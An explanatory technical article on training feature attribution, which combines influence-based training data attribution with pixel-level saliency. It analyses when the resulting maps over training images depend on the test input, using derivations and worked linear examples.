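# Whether explanations that attribute predictions to training data depend on the test input

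## How predictions are explained by training examples and by pixels

Training data attribution and feature attribution are two ways to explain the output of a machine learning model. Training data attribution scores each training example by its influence on a prediction. Feature attribution scores the parts of a single input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, by their importance for a number the model computes.

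Bacha and George (2025) combine the two kinds of explanation in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They found the training photographs that mattered most to a prediction, then drew a heatmap over each to mark the region that mattered. They call the method training feature attribution and each heatmap a training map. A training map is meant to explain one particular prediction. If it stayed the same whatever test photograph the model received, it would describe only the training photograph.

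### Loss, gradient and test input

Most programs that sort photographs into classes such as dog, sheep and cow are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written collectively as $\theta$. Given an image, the formula produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

Developers set the parameters by means of training examples. A training example $z=(x,y)$ is an image $x$ together with a label $y$, normally the class to which the image belongs. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on that example. For classification the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training consists of many small changes to $\theta$ that bring the average loss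 down. The direction of each change comes from the parameter gradient,

$$g(z)=\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),$$

a list with one entry for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss on $z$ would rise if that parameter grew slightly, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

The test input is the image whose prediction someone wants to explain. Once it has a label, it also has a loss and a gradient, and the choice of label affects what the explanation shows. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses the class that the network predicted, so its explanations concern why the network made that prediction. Using the true label instead shows which training examples pushed the network towards the right answer or away from it. We write $z_*$ for the test input $x_*$ together with its label.

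### Scoring the training examples

A training data attribution method is a function $S(z,z_*)$ that takes a training example $z$ and a test input $z_*$ and returns a number. Usually, a positive number means that training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z_*$, so the example is called helpful, and a negative number means that it raises the loss, so the example is called harmful. The explanation for a given test input consists of the training examples with the highest scores, and sometimes those with the lowest. Examples can also be ranked by the size of their scores regardless of sign. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) calls the top examples in that ranking the most influential and distinguishes them from the most helpful.

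The documentation page *What is Training Data Attribution?* from quanda, a software library for evaluating training data attribution methods, groups the methods by what they compute: the effect of removing an example and retraining, the example's contribution during training, its weight in a simpler substitute model, or its similarity to the test input. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes another family, based on game theory, that estimates an example's average contribution across many subsets of the training data.

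Influence functions belong to the retraining group. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The underlying question is what the loss on the test input would have been without the training example. Retraining the network once per example would answer it, at a prohibitive price. Koh and Liang instead supposed that the weight of $z$ in the average loss grows by a tiny amount $\epsilon$. The best parameters then shift by $-\epsilon H^{-1}g(z)$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It records how strongly the rest of the training data resist a move in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the test input gives the change in test loss, and reversing the sign makes helpful examples positive:

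$$S_{\mathrm{IF}}(z,z_*)=g(z_*)^\top H^{-1}g(z).$$

(Koh and Liang's own formula keeps the minus sign, so their helpful examples are negative. Anyone comparing papers has to check this each time.)

The estimate rests on assumptions that neural networks violate, mainly that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Koh and Liang tested it on a small image network that had not finished training. They removed influential examples, trained further, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews later work that found discrepancies between the estimates and true retraining in deep networks. It also describes the usual fix, which is to replace $H$ with an approximation and add a small constant along its diagonal.

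A training image can have a high influence score without resembling the test image. In a task that involved telling dogs from fish, Koh and Liang found that some of the training images most helpful for recognising a particular fish were photographs of dogs.

A simpler score drops the Hessian. One training step of size $\eta$ on the example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,g(z)$. To a first approximation, the loss on the test input then changes by $-\eta\,g(z_*)\cdot g(z)$. The dot product of the two gradients,

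$$S_{\mathrm{dot}}(z,z_*)=g(z_*)\cdot g(z),$$

is therefore positive when a step that suits the training example also suits the test input. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built their method TracIn on this. It adds up the dot products over several saved states of the network, each multiplied by the step size in use at the time, and it calls the helpful examples proponents and the harmful ones opponents. On a handwritten-digit task the first-order estimate of each step's effect correlated at 0.978 with the real change in test loss. TracIn and influence functions also answer different questions. If the training set holds two copies of the same photograph, deleting one changes almost nothing, so an estimate of deletion comes out small for both, whereas a sum over training steps credits each copy with what it did.

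The dot product has a weakness that matters for everything later. It grows with the length of the training gradient, and examples that the network fits badly have long gradients. Take a test gradient of (1, 0), a typical training example with gradient (2, 0) and an odd one with gradient (5, 12). The dot products are 2 and 5, so the odd example wins, although its gradient points mostly elsewhere. Grad-Cos divides by both lengths and keeps only the cosine of the angle:

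$$S_{\mathrm{GC}}(z,z_*)=\frac{g(z_*)\cdot g(z)}{\lVert g(z_*)\rVert\,\lVert g(z)\rVert}.$$

Now the typical example scores 1 and the odd one about 0.38. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, made a similar correction to influence functions, dividing the influence by the size of the parameter shift that the training example causes. Bacha and George showed that when the constant added to the Hessian is large, this corrected influence ranks training examples much as Grad-Cos does. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to measure similarity with gradients. It proves that, for common kinds of network, two inputs whose outputs have the same parameter gradient must have the same output.

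Representer methods take the substitute-model route. Just before its class scores, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features $f$, and the last layer multiplies these by a weight matrix. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, considered a last layer trained with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of its weights. At the end of such training the gradient is zero, and rearranging that equation expresses the weights as a sum over the $n$ training examples. The class scores $\Phi$ for a test input follow at once:

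$$\Phi(x_*)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,(f_i\cdot f_*),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i,\theta)}{\partial \Phi(x_i)}.$$

Each term of the sum is the score of one training example. The score is large when the example's features resemble those of the test input and the example's weight $\alpha_i$ is large. The weight is large when the network's output for that training example still falls short of the label. Positive terms raise the network's output for the class, and negative terms lower it.

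Few networks are trained with the required penalty, so Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer to reproduce the original outputs. Strictly, the explanation applies to the retrained network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, its outputs matched the original ones almost perfectly. The sum explains a class score, not a loss. Garima and colleagues point out that, for a misclassified test input, excitatory examples therefore correspond to opponents and inhibitory ones to proponents.

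Plain feature similarity is the oldest idea and the cheapest. In the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), it appears as a distance between the last hidden layers of the network for the two images,

$$S_{\mathrm{sim}}(z,z_*)=-\lVert h(x)-h(x_*)\rVert,$$

where $h$ stands for the activations of that layer. Measured on raw pixels instead, the distance would not involve the network at all. Labels and losses play no part, and so the score has no harmful end: a distant example is merely irrelevant. The gap between this and the gradient scores can be wide. *GradientSpace*, a paper on sorting training data for language models, compared the two for 500 pairs of texts in the model Llama 2-7B. Similarity between the *GradientSpace* (2025) pairs in the model's input representation was a poor predictor of similarity between their gradients.

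### Scoring the pixels

Feature attribution explains a number that depends on the image, usually the score $F_c(x)$ of a class $c$. The simplest method differentiates that score with respect to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates this method with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the input gradient $\partial F_c/\partial x$. A saliency map shows the absolute values of this gradient as a heatmap, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. The parameter gradient instead holds the image fixed and varies the network's parameters.

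Raw input gradients look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced this to derivatives that fluctuate sharply between images no person could tell apart. Their remedy adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes the map $M_c$ each time and averages:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_c(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference. *AdaptGrad* (2024) later showed that the averaging adds some noise of its own, because a few of the noisy copies contain values that no real image can have.

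*Grad-CAM* (2016) shows which regions of an image a class score depends on, but not in fine detail. It uses the last convolutional layer of the network, which consists of many small grids that each record roughly where in the image some pattern occurs. The method weights each grid by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds up the weighted grids, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The result is a blurred patch over, for example, a dog.

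Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) addresses a different fault of gradients. Once a network's score for "zebra" is very high, a few more stripes hardly raise it, so the gradient at the stripes can be close to zero even though the whole prediction depends on them. Smilkov and colleagues cite this saturation as the reason for LRP and several related methods. LRP starts from the class score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the shares reach the pixels. The total stays nearly constant, so the pixel values add up to roughly the original score.

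### What each family leaves out

In one of Bacha and George's cases, their network mistook a sheep for a dog. A saliency map of that photograph could mark the parts of the animal that raised the dog score, perhaps its head or coat. It could not show which training images led the network to associate such a head or coat with dogs, because the map is computed without the training set.

Grad-Cos, a training data attribution method, returned two training photographs as the most harmful for this test input: a dalmatian that resembled the sheep, and a picture of a dog and a sheep together. The list alone doesn't show whether the dog, the sheep or the grass mattered in the second picture. Poché and colleagues describe the same difficulty for people who look at similar examples. Shown two objects that are both red and round, a person may credit the colour when the model used the shape. In Bacha and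 George's case, the training map resolved the ambiguity by marking the dog.

They obtained the map by applying feature attribution to the score $S(z,z_*)$ rather than to the usual class score. This is possible because $S$ also depends on the pixels of the training image and can be differentiated with respect to them. The formula for $S$ determines whether the map changes with the test input.

### Where the test input can make a difference

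The test input can affect which training examples a combined explanation includes, the score and sign of each example, and which pixels the map marks in them. Each of these can be independent of the test input or have class-level or instance-level dependence on it. Class-level dependence means that the explanation changes only when the class of the test input changes, while instance-level dependence means that it also changes between test inputs of the same class.

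| | No dependence | Class-level | Instance-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples that appear | One list for every test input | One list for all dogs, another for all sheep | Different lists for two photographs of sheep |
| Score and sign | Each training example has a fixed score | A training example helps all sheep equally and harms all dogs equally | The same training example helps one sheep and harms another |
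| Pixels marked | The same region of a training image every time | In a picture of a dog with its owner, the dog for test inputs of dogs and the owner for test inputs of people | The dog's muzzle for one test dog, its legs for another |

One part of an explanation can depend on the test input while another part does not. A training example with a very large gradient may rank first for many test inputs, even though its score differs each time. A system might also retrieve different training images for each test input and draw an ordinary saliency map on each image for that image's own class. The list of images would then change with the test input, but the map on any given image would stay the same.

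Class-level and instance-level dependence are easy to confuse, because a single score can contain both. Hanawa and colleagues separated them for a linear classifier, a network with only one layer of weights. There the parameter gradient is the product of two things: the image $x$, and the residual $r$, which is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the label. The cosine splits accordingly:

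$$S_{\mathrm{GC}}(z,z_*)=\cos(r,r_*)\,\cos(x,x_*).$$

The residual factor mostly reflects class and can be negative only when the two labels differ. The second factor compares the images.

To test how much the residual contributes in a deep network, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged existing classes into two large ones, trained a network on those, and checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the same original class as the test input. The cosine similarity between residuals alone did about as well as chance. It carried information about the merged label but almost no information about the original class, and identifying that class required the rest of the gradient. An explanation can therefore change when the test input's label changes and still not distinguish between inputs that share a label.

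This is a serious defect for someone asking about one prediction. A person who wants to know why the network took this sheep for a dog gets little from an explanation that would be identical for every image the network calls a dog. Barshan and colleagues argue that a list of training examples does not inspire confidence when several seemingly different inputs all bring up the same few badly fitted examples. But an explanation that varies with the test input can still be wrong, as a heatmap of random noise drawn afresh for each input would be. And if a network recognises every sheep by the same mark in the corner of the picture, the correct training map is the same for every sheep.

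Someone auditing a whole dataset may do better without a separate test input. The standard method is self-influence, $S(z,z)$, which uses each training example as its own test input. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a tenth of the emails in a spam-filtering dataset and used self-influence to decide which emails to inspect first. This recovered the flipped labels faster than inspecting emails at random or in order of training loss. Garima and colleagues ran a similar trial on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels wrong. TracIn placed more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and representer values placed fewer than half there. The representer ranking in that trial used only the weights $\alpha_i$, which don't depend on a test input.

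Finding the same training examples behind many predictions can itself be informative. Yeh and colleagues looked at 12 test photographs of antelopes that their network had misclassified as deer, and the same four training images appeared among the top inhibitory examples for all 12. Each of the four showed an antelope labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. This is a rather generic explanation for any one of the photographs, but it showed the developers which labels to fix.

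## When the formula lets a training map change with the test input

### A saliency map drawn over the retrieved image

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of explanation is to retrieve the most influential training images and then draw an ordinary saliency map on each. For a training image $x$ with label $y$ the heatmap is

$$m_{\mathrm{own}}(x)=\frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x},$$

the input gradient of the network's own score for that image. The test input $x_*$ does not occur in the formula. If a photograph of a dog with its owner ranks first for a hundred test inputs, all hundred explanations contain the same heatmap.

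Heatmaps on training images can seem to depend on the test input even when they don't, because different test inputs usually lead to different training images, which have different heatmaps. Comparing the two heatmaps of a training image retrieved for two test inputs shows whether its map changes with the input.

Small fixes don't help much. Multiplying the heatmap by the influence score changes its brightness and perhaps its sign, but not its pattern. Differentiating the score of the class predicted for the test input, instead of the training image's own class, makes the map depend on the predicted class. But any two test images predicted to be dogs still get the same map.

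### Differentiating the influence score

The alternative is to ask which pixels of the training image account for its influence score. Influence functions and the plain dot product share the form

$$S(z,z_*)=g(z_*)^\top B\,g(z),$$

where $B$ is a symmetric matrix: $H^{-1}$ for influence functions, and the identity matrix, which changes nothing, for the dot product. Now hold the network, the test input and $B$ fixed, and vary the pixels of the training image. Only $g(z)$ responds. Let $J(x)=\partial g(z)/\partial x$ be the table of its derivatives, with a row for every parameter and a column for every pixel value. The chain rule gives the training map

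$$\nabla_x S(z,z_*)=J(x)^\top B\,g(z_*).$$

The test input enters the formula through its parameter gradient $g(z_*)$. If two test inputs have parallel gradients, their maps have the same pattern and differ at most in strength and sign. Gradients that are not parallel usually give different maps, but they can give the same one, because $J(x)^\top$ compresses a gradient with one entry per parameter into a shorter list with one entry per input value. ResNet-18, the image network behind most of Bacha and George's maps, has about 11 million parameters, while a 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so many changes to the test gradient leave the map unchanged.

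Koh and Liang derived this map in 2017 from a question about retraining: how would the loss on the test input change if someone altered a training image slightly and trained the network again? They moved a little weight from the example $z$ to an altered copy $z_\delta=(x+\delta,y)$. The best parameters then shift in proportion to $-H^{-1}\big(g(z_\delta)-g(z)\big)$, and for a small alteration the difference between the two gradients is $J(x)\delta$. Replacing one of $n$ training examples outright changes the test loss by about

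$$-\frac1n\,g(z_*)^\top H^{-1}J(x)\,\delta .$$

If a pixel has a large positive value in the map, brightening it would make the training image more helpful to this test input.

Koh and Liang used the derivative mainly to design invisible changes to training images that flip a chosen prediction. Their 2017 paper also notes that the derivative can identify the features of a training example most responsible for a prediction, and uses it this way once. Bacha and George are therefore a little unfair when they write that the derivative's potential for explanation went unrecognised.

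In the application, a logistic regression used 127 features to predict whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children. For one of these, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient, and the derivative on those four showed that the feature marking a patient as a child contributed heavily to their influence. This feature did not stand out in the model's weights, since 14 others had larger ones. In a logistic regression the weights are also the input gradient of the output, so an own-output map would not have highlighted the feature either. The difference probably comes from the factor $H^{-1}$, which magnifies directions that the rest of the data hardly constrain.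 With only four children left, the data put almost no constraint on the direction of the child feature.

### The Grad-Cos map

Bacha and George's training map is the gradient of the Grad-Cos score with respect to the training pixels, $\nabla_x S_{\mathrm{GC}}(z,z_*)$. They preferred Grad-Cos to influence functions because it doesn't require inverting the Hessian and had done best in Hanawa and colleagues' tests of whether the retrieved examples make sense.

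The cosine also divides by the length of the training gradient, which itself depends on the pixels, so the derivative has an extra piece. Write $u=g(z)/\lVert g(z)\rVert$ and $u_*=g(z_*)/\lVert g(z_*)\rVert$ for the two gradients scaled to length 1. Then

$$\nabla_x S_{\mathrm{GC}}=\frac{1}{\lVert g(z)\rVert}\,J(x)^\top\big(u_*-S_{\mathrm{GC}}\,u\big).$$

The bracket contains the test direction minus its component along the training gradient. If the training set holds an exact duplicate of the test image with the same label, the duplicate ranks first with a cosine of 1. The cosine cannot rise higher, so the bracket is zero and the map is blank. A near-duplicate gives a very faint map, and once a program has stretched the brightness for display, the viewer sees whatever small difference remains between the two images.

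For ResNet-18 the table $J(x)$ would have more than a trillion entries, but Koh and Liang compute their map without writing it out, using two matrix-vector products. They first compute $v=H^{-1}g(z_*)$, without forming $H$, and can reuse it for every training example. They then compute $J(x)^\top v$ by double backpropagation. One ordinary backward pass through the network gives the parameter gradient $g(z)$, and the software records how that gradient was computed from the pixels. A second backward pass, through this record, gives the derivative of the single number $v\cdot g(z)$ with respect to every pixel at once. The Grad-Cos map can be computed the same way, with $g(z_*)$ in place of $v$ and the cosine in place of the dot product.

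Since the order of the two differentiations makes no difference, the same product has another reading:

$$J(x)^\top v=\frac{d}{dt}\,\nabla_x L(z,\theta+t\,v)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

For the dot-product score, where $v=g(z_*)$, the training map is the change in the saliency map of the loss on the training image after the network takes one small training step on the test input, apart from a constant factor and a reversed sign. An own-output map depends only on the network's current state, while the training map compares that state with the one after the step, which the test input determines.

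In most image networks, the derivative misses some changes in the influence score. Units in these networks typically pass a positive input on unchanged and output zero otherwise. Bacha and George correctly observe that such networks have a derivative almost everywhere, but the weights feeding a unit have a gradient of zero while the unit is off and usually a non-zero gradient as soon as it is on. The influence score therefore jumps when a change in a pixel's value switches a unit on or off, and the derivative on either side does not include the jump. Koh and Liang found a related problem with a classifier whose loss has a corner. Influence estimates from the raw derivatives were far too large, but estimates from a slightly rounded version of the loss correlated at 0.95 with the effects of actual retraining.

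Training maps are as noisy as other gradient maps, so Bacha and George apply SmoothGrad to them. They add noise only to the training image, not to the test input. They recommend about 50 noisy copies with noise of 5 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, which means 50 rounds of double backpropagation per map. This is practical because only the few top-ranked training images need maps. The smoothed map is still a function of the test gradient, so in principle it still depends on the test input, but smoothing can hide some of that dependence. If the maps for two test inputs differ only in fine speckle, averaging will make them look alike. Averaging also doesn't restore the missing jumps, since the derivative for each noisy copy leaves them out.

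The network's design limits how finely a map can vary. Vision transformers first cut an image into square patches, and with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, Bacha and George's maps were blocky and often nearly uniform within a patch. They also made maps at intermediate layers of ResNet-18 by comparing loss gradients with respect to a layer's activations, averaging the result over the layer's channels and enlarging it to the size of the image. The same object stayed highlighted at most depths, but at the last convolutional layer the highlighted area covered much more of the image.

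### Which text methods differentiate the influence

Researchers had used the idea of a training map for text before Bacha and George applied it to photographs. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name training-feature attribution for a group of methods for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. In the paper's example, a classifier flags the message "yo! that's sick" as toxic, and the explanation retrieves the training message "shut up!" and highlights its exclamation mark.

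A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the influence score has a derivative with respect to those numbers even though words themselves can't change by small amounts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues average the derivative over each word's list. The average keeps its sign, so a word can count for or against. Koh and Liang's framework also lets the analyst swap one word for another and take the difference between the two influence scores. This avoids derivatives with respect to the input and depends on the test input in the same way, though Koh and Liang had not tried it on discrete data.

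The text methods differ in whether they depend on the test input. One variant takes the gradient of the influence with respect to the training example's features, so it follows the formula above and can change with the test input. The paper is unclear about the others. Its appendix describes the gradient for a word as that of the network's output before the final conversion to probabilities, "or instance attribution score", and does not specify which variant uses which. This matters because a variant that differentiates the training example's own output is retrieve-then-highlight, and its marks on a given training text do not change with the test input.

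Another variant marks words without using a gradient. It fits a small classifier to separate the most influential training texts from the least influential ones by the words they contain, then uses each word's weight as its mark. The weights depend on the test input because the influence scores do. But a word has the same weight wherever it occurs, so "!" gets the same mark in every training text, and reordering the words in a text would not change their marks.

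To find individual suspicious words, Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend adding up the important words over a whole validation set. Differences in the marked words between test inputs then hardly matter, because the aim is to find a fault in the dataset, which the sum describes.

### When only the class of the test input matters

Computing gradients for all of a model's parameters takes a lot of computation, so many implementations use only those of the last layer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this for their influence scores. Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of the network in their dog and fish task. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes a last-layer method that measures influence by an inner product of features. Using only the last layer reduces test dependence. The argument for this below is derived from the formulas and is not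 a published finding.

The last layer is itself a linear classifier that takes the features $f$ as its input. Its gradient is therefore the product of $f$ and the residual $r$, the list of prediction errors, and the dot product of two such gradients factorises as the cosine did for Hanawa and colleagues:

$$S=(r_*\cdot r)\,(f_*\cdot f).$$

Both $r$ and $f$ depend on the pixels of the training image, so the product rule gives

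$$\nabla_x S=(f_*\cdot f)\Big(\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} r_*+(r_*\cdot r)\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} f_* .$$

The derivatives with respect to $x$ still run through the whole network, as Koh and Liang note about their own last-layer experiment, but the test input appears only as $r_*$ and $f_*$. If a second test input has the residual $a\,r_*$ and the features $b\,f_*$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, both terms scale by $ab$ and the map keeps its pattern. With Grad-Cos the map also keeps its strength, since the cosine does not depend on length. When residuals and features are nearly parallel within a class, the map depends on the test input's class and very little else about that input.

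Residuals often are nearly parallel. With two classes and a given label, the residual is always $(-q,q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the wrong class, so all test inputs with that label have exactly parallel residuals. More classes leave some room. Take three test photographs of sheep, for which the network gives these probabilities to sheep, dog and cow:

| Test photograph | Probabilities | Residual |
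|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | −0.10, 0.08, 0.02 |
| B | 0.60, 0.32, 0.08 | −0.40, 0.32, 0.08 |
| C | 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | −0.10, 0.02, 0.08 |

The network assigns B's label a much lower probability than A's, but B's residual points in the same direction as A's and is four times as long. C's residual points in a different direction because its runner-up is the cow, and the cosine between the residuals of A and C is about 0.79. For any two test inputs with the same label, this cosine cannot fall below 0.5, however the network divides the remaining probability.

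There is a known reason to expect something similar for the features. In classifiers trained well past the point where they fit every training example, researchers have observed neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of all training images in a class gather closely around one point. If test images of the class landed at the same point, their features would be parallel. But neural collapse describes training images, and test images may not cluster as tightly, especially the misclassified ones that people most want explained. How much the features still differ between test inputs has to be measured.

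The sign of the factorised score also depends on the class labels. Many networks have last-layer features that are never negative, so $f_*\cdot f$ is not negative either, and the residual factor is negative only when the labels differ. A training image with the same label as the test input therefore can't count as harmful. Koh and Liang saw this in a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training 7 was helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 was harmful. When they included it, many of the harmful examples were 7s. The Hessian can thus correct the signs, but it cannot separate test inputs whose gradients are parallel, because multiplying those gradients by the same matrix leaves them parallel.

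Gradients from earlier layers are the more promising option. They contain the activations of those layers, which have passed through fewer layers that could discard the differences between two sheep. Hanawa and colleagues' experiment with merged classes is consistent with this, since the original class could be identified from the full gradient but not from the residuals alone.

### A linear model with two features

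Several kinds of map can be checked by hand in a small example. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Its training data are the point $(1,1)$ with label 2 and the point $(1,-1)$ with label 0. Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, gives the weights $(1,1)$ and fits both points exactly. The test inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the model predicts 1 for each.

A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels,

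$$w\cdot x_*=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i,\qquad \alpha_i=x_*^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i,$$

where $X$ is the table with the training points as its rows. Here $X^\top X$ is twice the identity matrix, so $\alpha_i=\tfrac12\,x_*\cdot x_i$. For either test input the point $(1,1)$ has $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and contributes $\tfrac12\times2=1$, the whole prediction. The point $(1,-1)$ contributes nothing, because its label is 0. Training data attribution with this score returns the same explanation for both test inputs.

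The contribution of the training point $(1,1)$ is a sum over its two features. For the test input $(1,0)$ all the credit goes to the first feature, and for $(0,1)$ it all goes to the second, though the score is 1 in both cases. An own-output map does not show this change. The version that multiplies each input gradient by the feature's value assigns 1 to each feature of this training point, whatever the test input.

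The split also requires multiplying by the feature's value. The derivative of $\alpha_i$ with respect to the training point, with $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ held fixed, is $\tfrac12x_*$. This is $(\tfrac12,0)$ for one test input and $(0,\tfrac12)$ for the other, and it is the same for the training points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. A map of this derivative passes any check for test dependence, but it shows only the test input and contains no information about the training example.

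Bacha and George work through a similar example with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights. All but one of their training points lie on the first axis, $(x_{i1},0)$, and the last is $(0,c)$. Each label is the sum of the two features. For a test input $(0,t)$, they show that the last point receives the entire prediction, $tc^2/(c^2+\lambda)$, and that all of it belongs to that point's second feature. This confirms that the method can find the right feature of the right example. It can't show a map changing with the test input, because each training point has only one non-zero feature, which receives all of that point's credit. Another test input would change the amounts but not the shape of each map.

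The two-feature example also shows that credit is not the same as the effect of altering the data. If we change the training point $(1,1)$ to $(1+\delta_1,1+\delta_2)$, keep its label and refit the model, both weights become $2/(2+\delta_1+\delta_2)$. The prediction for either test input therefore falls by about $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$, so changing either training feature by the same amount has the same effect on both predictions.

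| Map over the training point (1, 1) | Test input (1, 0) | Test input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Own output, gradient times feature value | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Split of the training point's contribution | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plain gradient of $\alpha$, matrix held fixed | (½, 0) | (0, ½) |
| Change in the prediction after refitting | (−½, −½) | (−½, −½) |

Koh and Liang's formula agrees with the last row, as it should, since it estimates the effect of refitting. So in this case the gradient of an influence score gives a map that does not change, although the general formula allows it to. The reason is that the model fits the training point exactly. For any model with one output $F$ and a loss $\ell(F)$, the parameter gradient is $g(z)=\ell'(F)\,\nabla_\theta F$, and with $v=B\,g(z_*)$ the training map becomes

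$$\nabla_x S=\ell''(F)\,(v\cdot\nabla_\theta F)\,\nabla_x F\;+\;\ell'(F)\,\nabla_x\big(v\cdot\nabla_\theta F\big).$$

The part with $\ell''$ is the own-output map multiplied by a number, so the test input can change its strength and sign but not its pattern. Any change in pattern must come from the part with $\ell'$. For squared error, $\ell'$ is proportional to the model's error on the training example, so when that error is zero, the whole map is a rescaled own-output map. This is true for deep networks as well as linear models.

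Classifiers with the usual logarithmic loss avoid this. In the two-class case, $\ell'$ has size $q$, the probability of the wrong class, and $\ell''$ equals $q(1-q)$. Both shrink together as the fit improves, so the part that can change the pattern never becomes negligible compared with the other. Grad-Cos removes the own-output part entirely, because with one output $\ell'$ affects only the gradient's length and sign, and the cosine does not depend on length.

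Even then, the way a program draws the map can hide the difference. Suppose the same points are inputs to a linear two-class classifier without a constant term, and the training and test labels agree. Grad-Cos is then the cosine between the inputs. Its gradient at the training point $(1,1)$ is about $(0.35,-0.35)$ for the test input $(1,0)$ and $(-0.35,0.35)$ for $(0,1)$. The two maps are exact opposites, so a heatmap of absolute values shows them as identical. With more than two features, the absolute values would usually differ too, but the signs would still be lost. Bacha and George's formula for pixel maps keeps the signs, while their formula for maps at intermediate layers takes absolute values.

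## Other designs that tie the explanation to both inputs

Differentiating the influence score with respect to each pixel is one way to let the test input shape a training map. Other designs divide a score into parts, one for each feature, image patch or word. How much the test input can change the training side of the explanation depends on what those parts are. Some recent designs deliberately drop the single test input.

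### A support vector machine as the last layer

Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025), in *DualXDA*, keep a trained network up to its last layer and replace that layer with a support vector machine. This is a linear classifier that tries to score the correct class at least 1 higher than any other. Fitting it means minimising

$$\tfrac12\lVert W\rVert^2+C\sum_i\xi_i,$$

where row $w_c$ of $W$ holds the weights for class $c$, $\xi_i$ is the amount by which training example $i$ falls short of the margin of 1, and $C$ sets the penalty for falling short. At the minimum, the weights of each class are a weighted sum of the training features, $w_c=\sum_i\lambda_{ic}f_i$. The class score for a test input with features $f_*$ is therefore

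$$w_c\cdot f_*=\sum_i\lambda_{ic}\,(f_i\cdot f_*),$$

and each term is the score of one training example.

Yeh and colleagues' representer scores have the same form, but their weights come from a different loss. The loss of a support vector machine is exactly zero for a training example that clears the margin, and such an example has $\lambda_{ic}=0$ for every class, so it can't appear in any explanation, whatever the test input. The test input only changes the order of the remaining examples, which are fixed in advance. In one setting, on a collection of animal photographs, a thousandth of the training images received all of the attribution.

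The sign of a score depends even less on the test input. The weight $\lambda_{ic}$ is never negative for a training example labelled $c$ and never positive for any other. So if the last-layer features are never negative, as in many networks, a training image's label alone determines whether it counts for or against "wolf".

Yolcu and colleagues also prove that, except for training examples exactly on the margin, the score equals an influence, defined as the rate at which the class score falls as the example loses weight in the fitting of the support vector machine. Because the features are fixed during that fitting, the score leaves out the example's effect on them during the original training. The score also explains the substitute classifier rather than the original, although the substitute's weights, class scores and predictions were close to those of the original on three datasets.

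The second half of the method attributes each score to pixels. Feature $k$ contributes $\lambda_{ic}f_{i,k}f_{*,k}$ to the score. Yolcu and colleagues use these contributions as the relevance at the last layer and run LRP twice, once with the network's activations for the test image and once with its activations for the training image. Each training example yields two heatmaps, one over each image.

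Added up over all training examples, the heatmaps on the test image give approximately its ordinary LRP map. The reason is that LRP is linear in the relevance it starts from. On a fixed image, the activations determine the proportions in which each unit divides its share, so the map for a sum of starting values is the sum of the separate maps. Over all training examples, feature $k$ of the test image starts with

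$$\sum_i\lambda_{ic}f_{i,k}f_{*,k}=w_{c,k}f_{*,k},$$

which is what LRP would assign to that feature if it started from the class score. The match is approximate because $w_c$ belongs to the substitute classifier.

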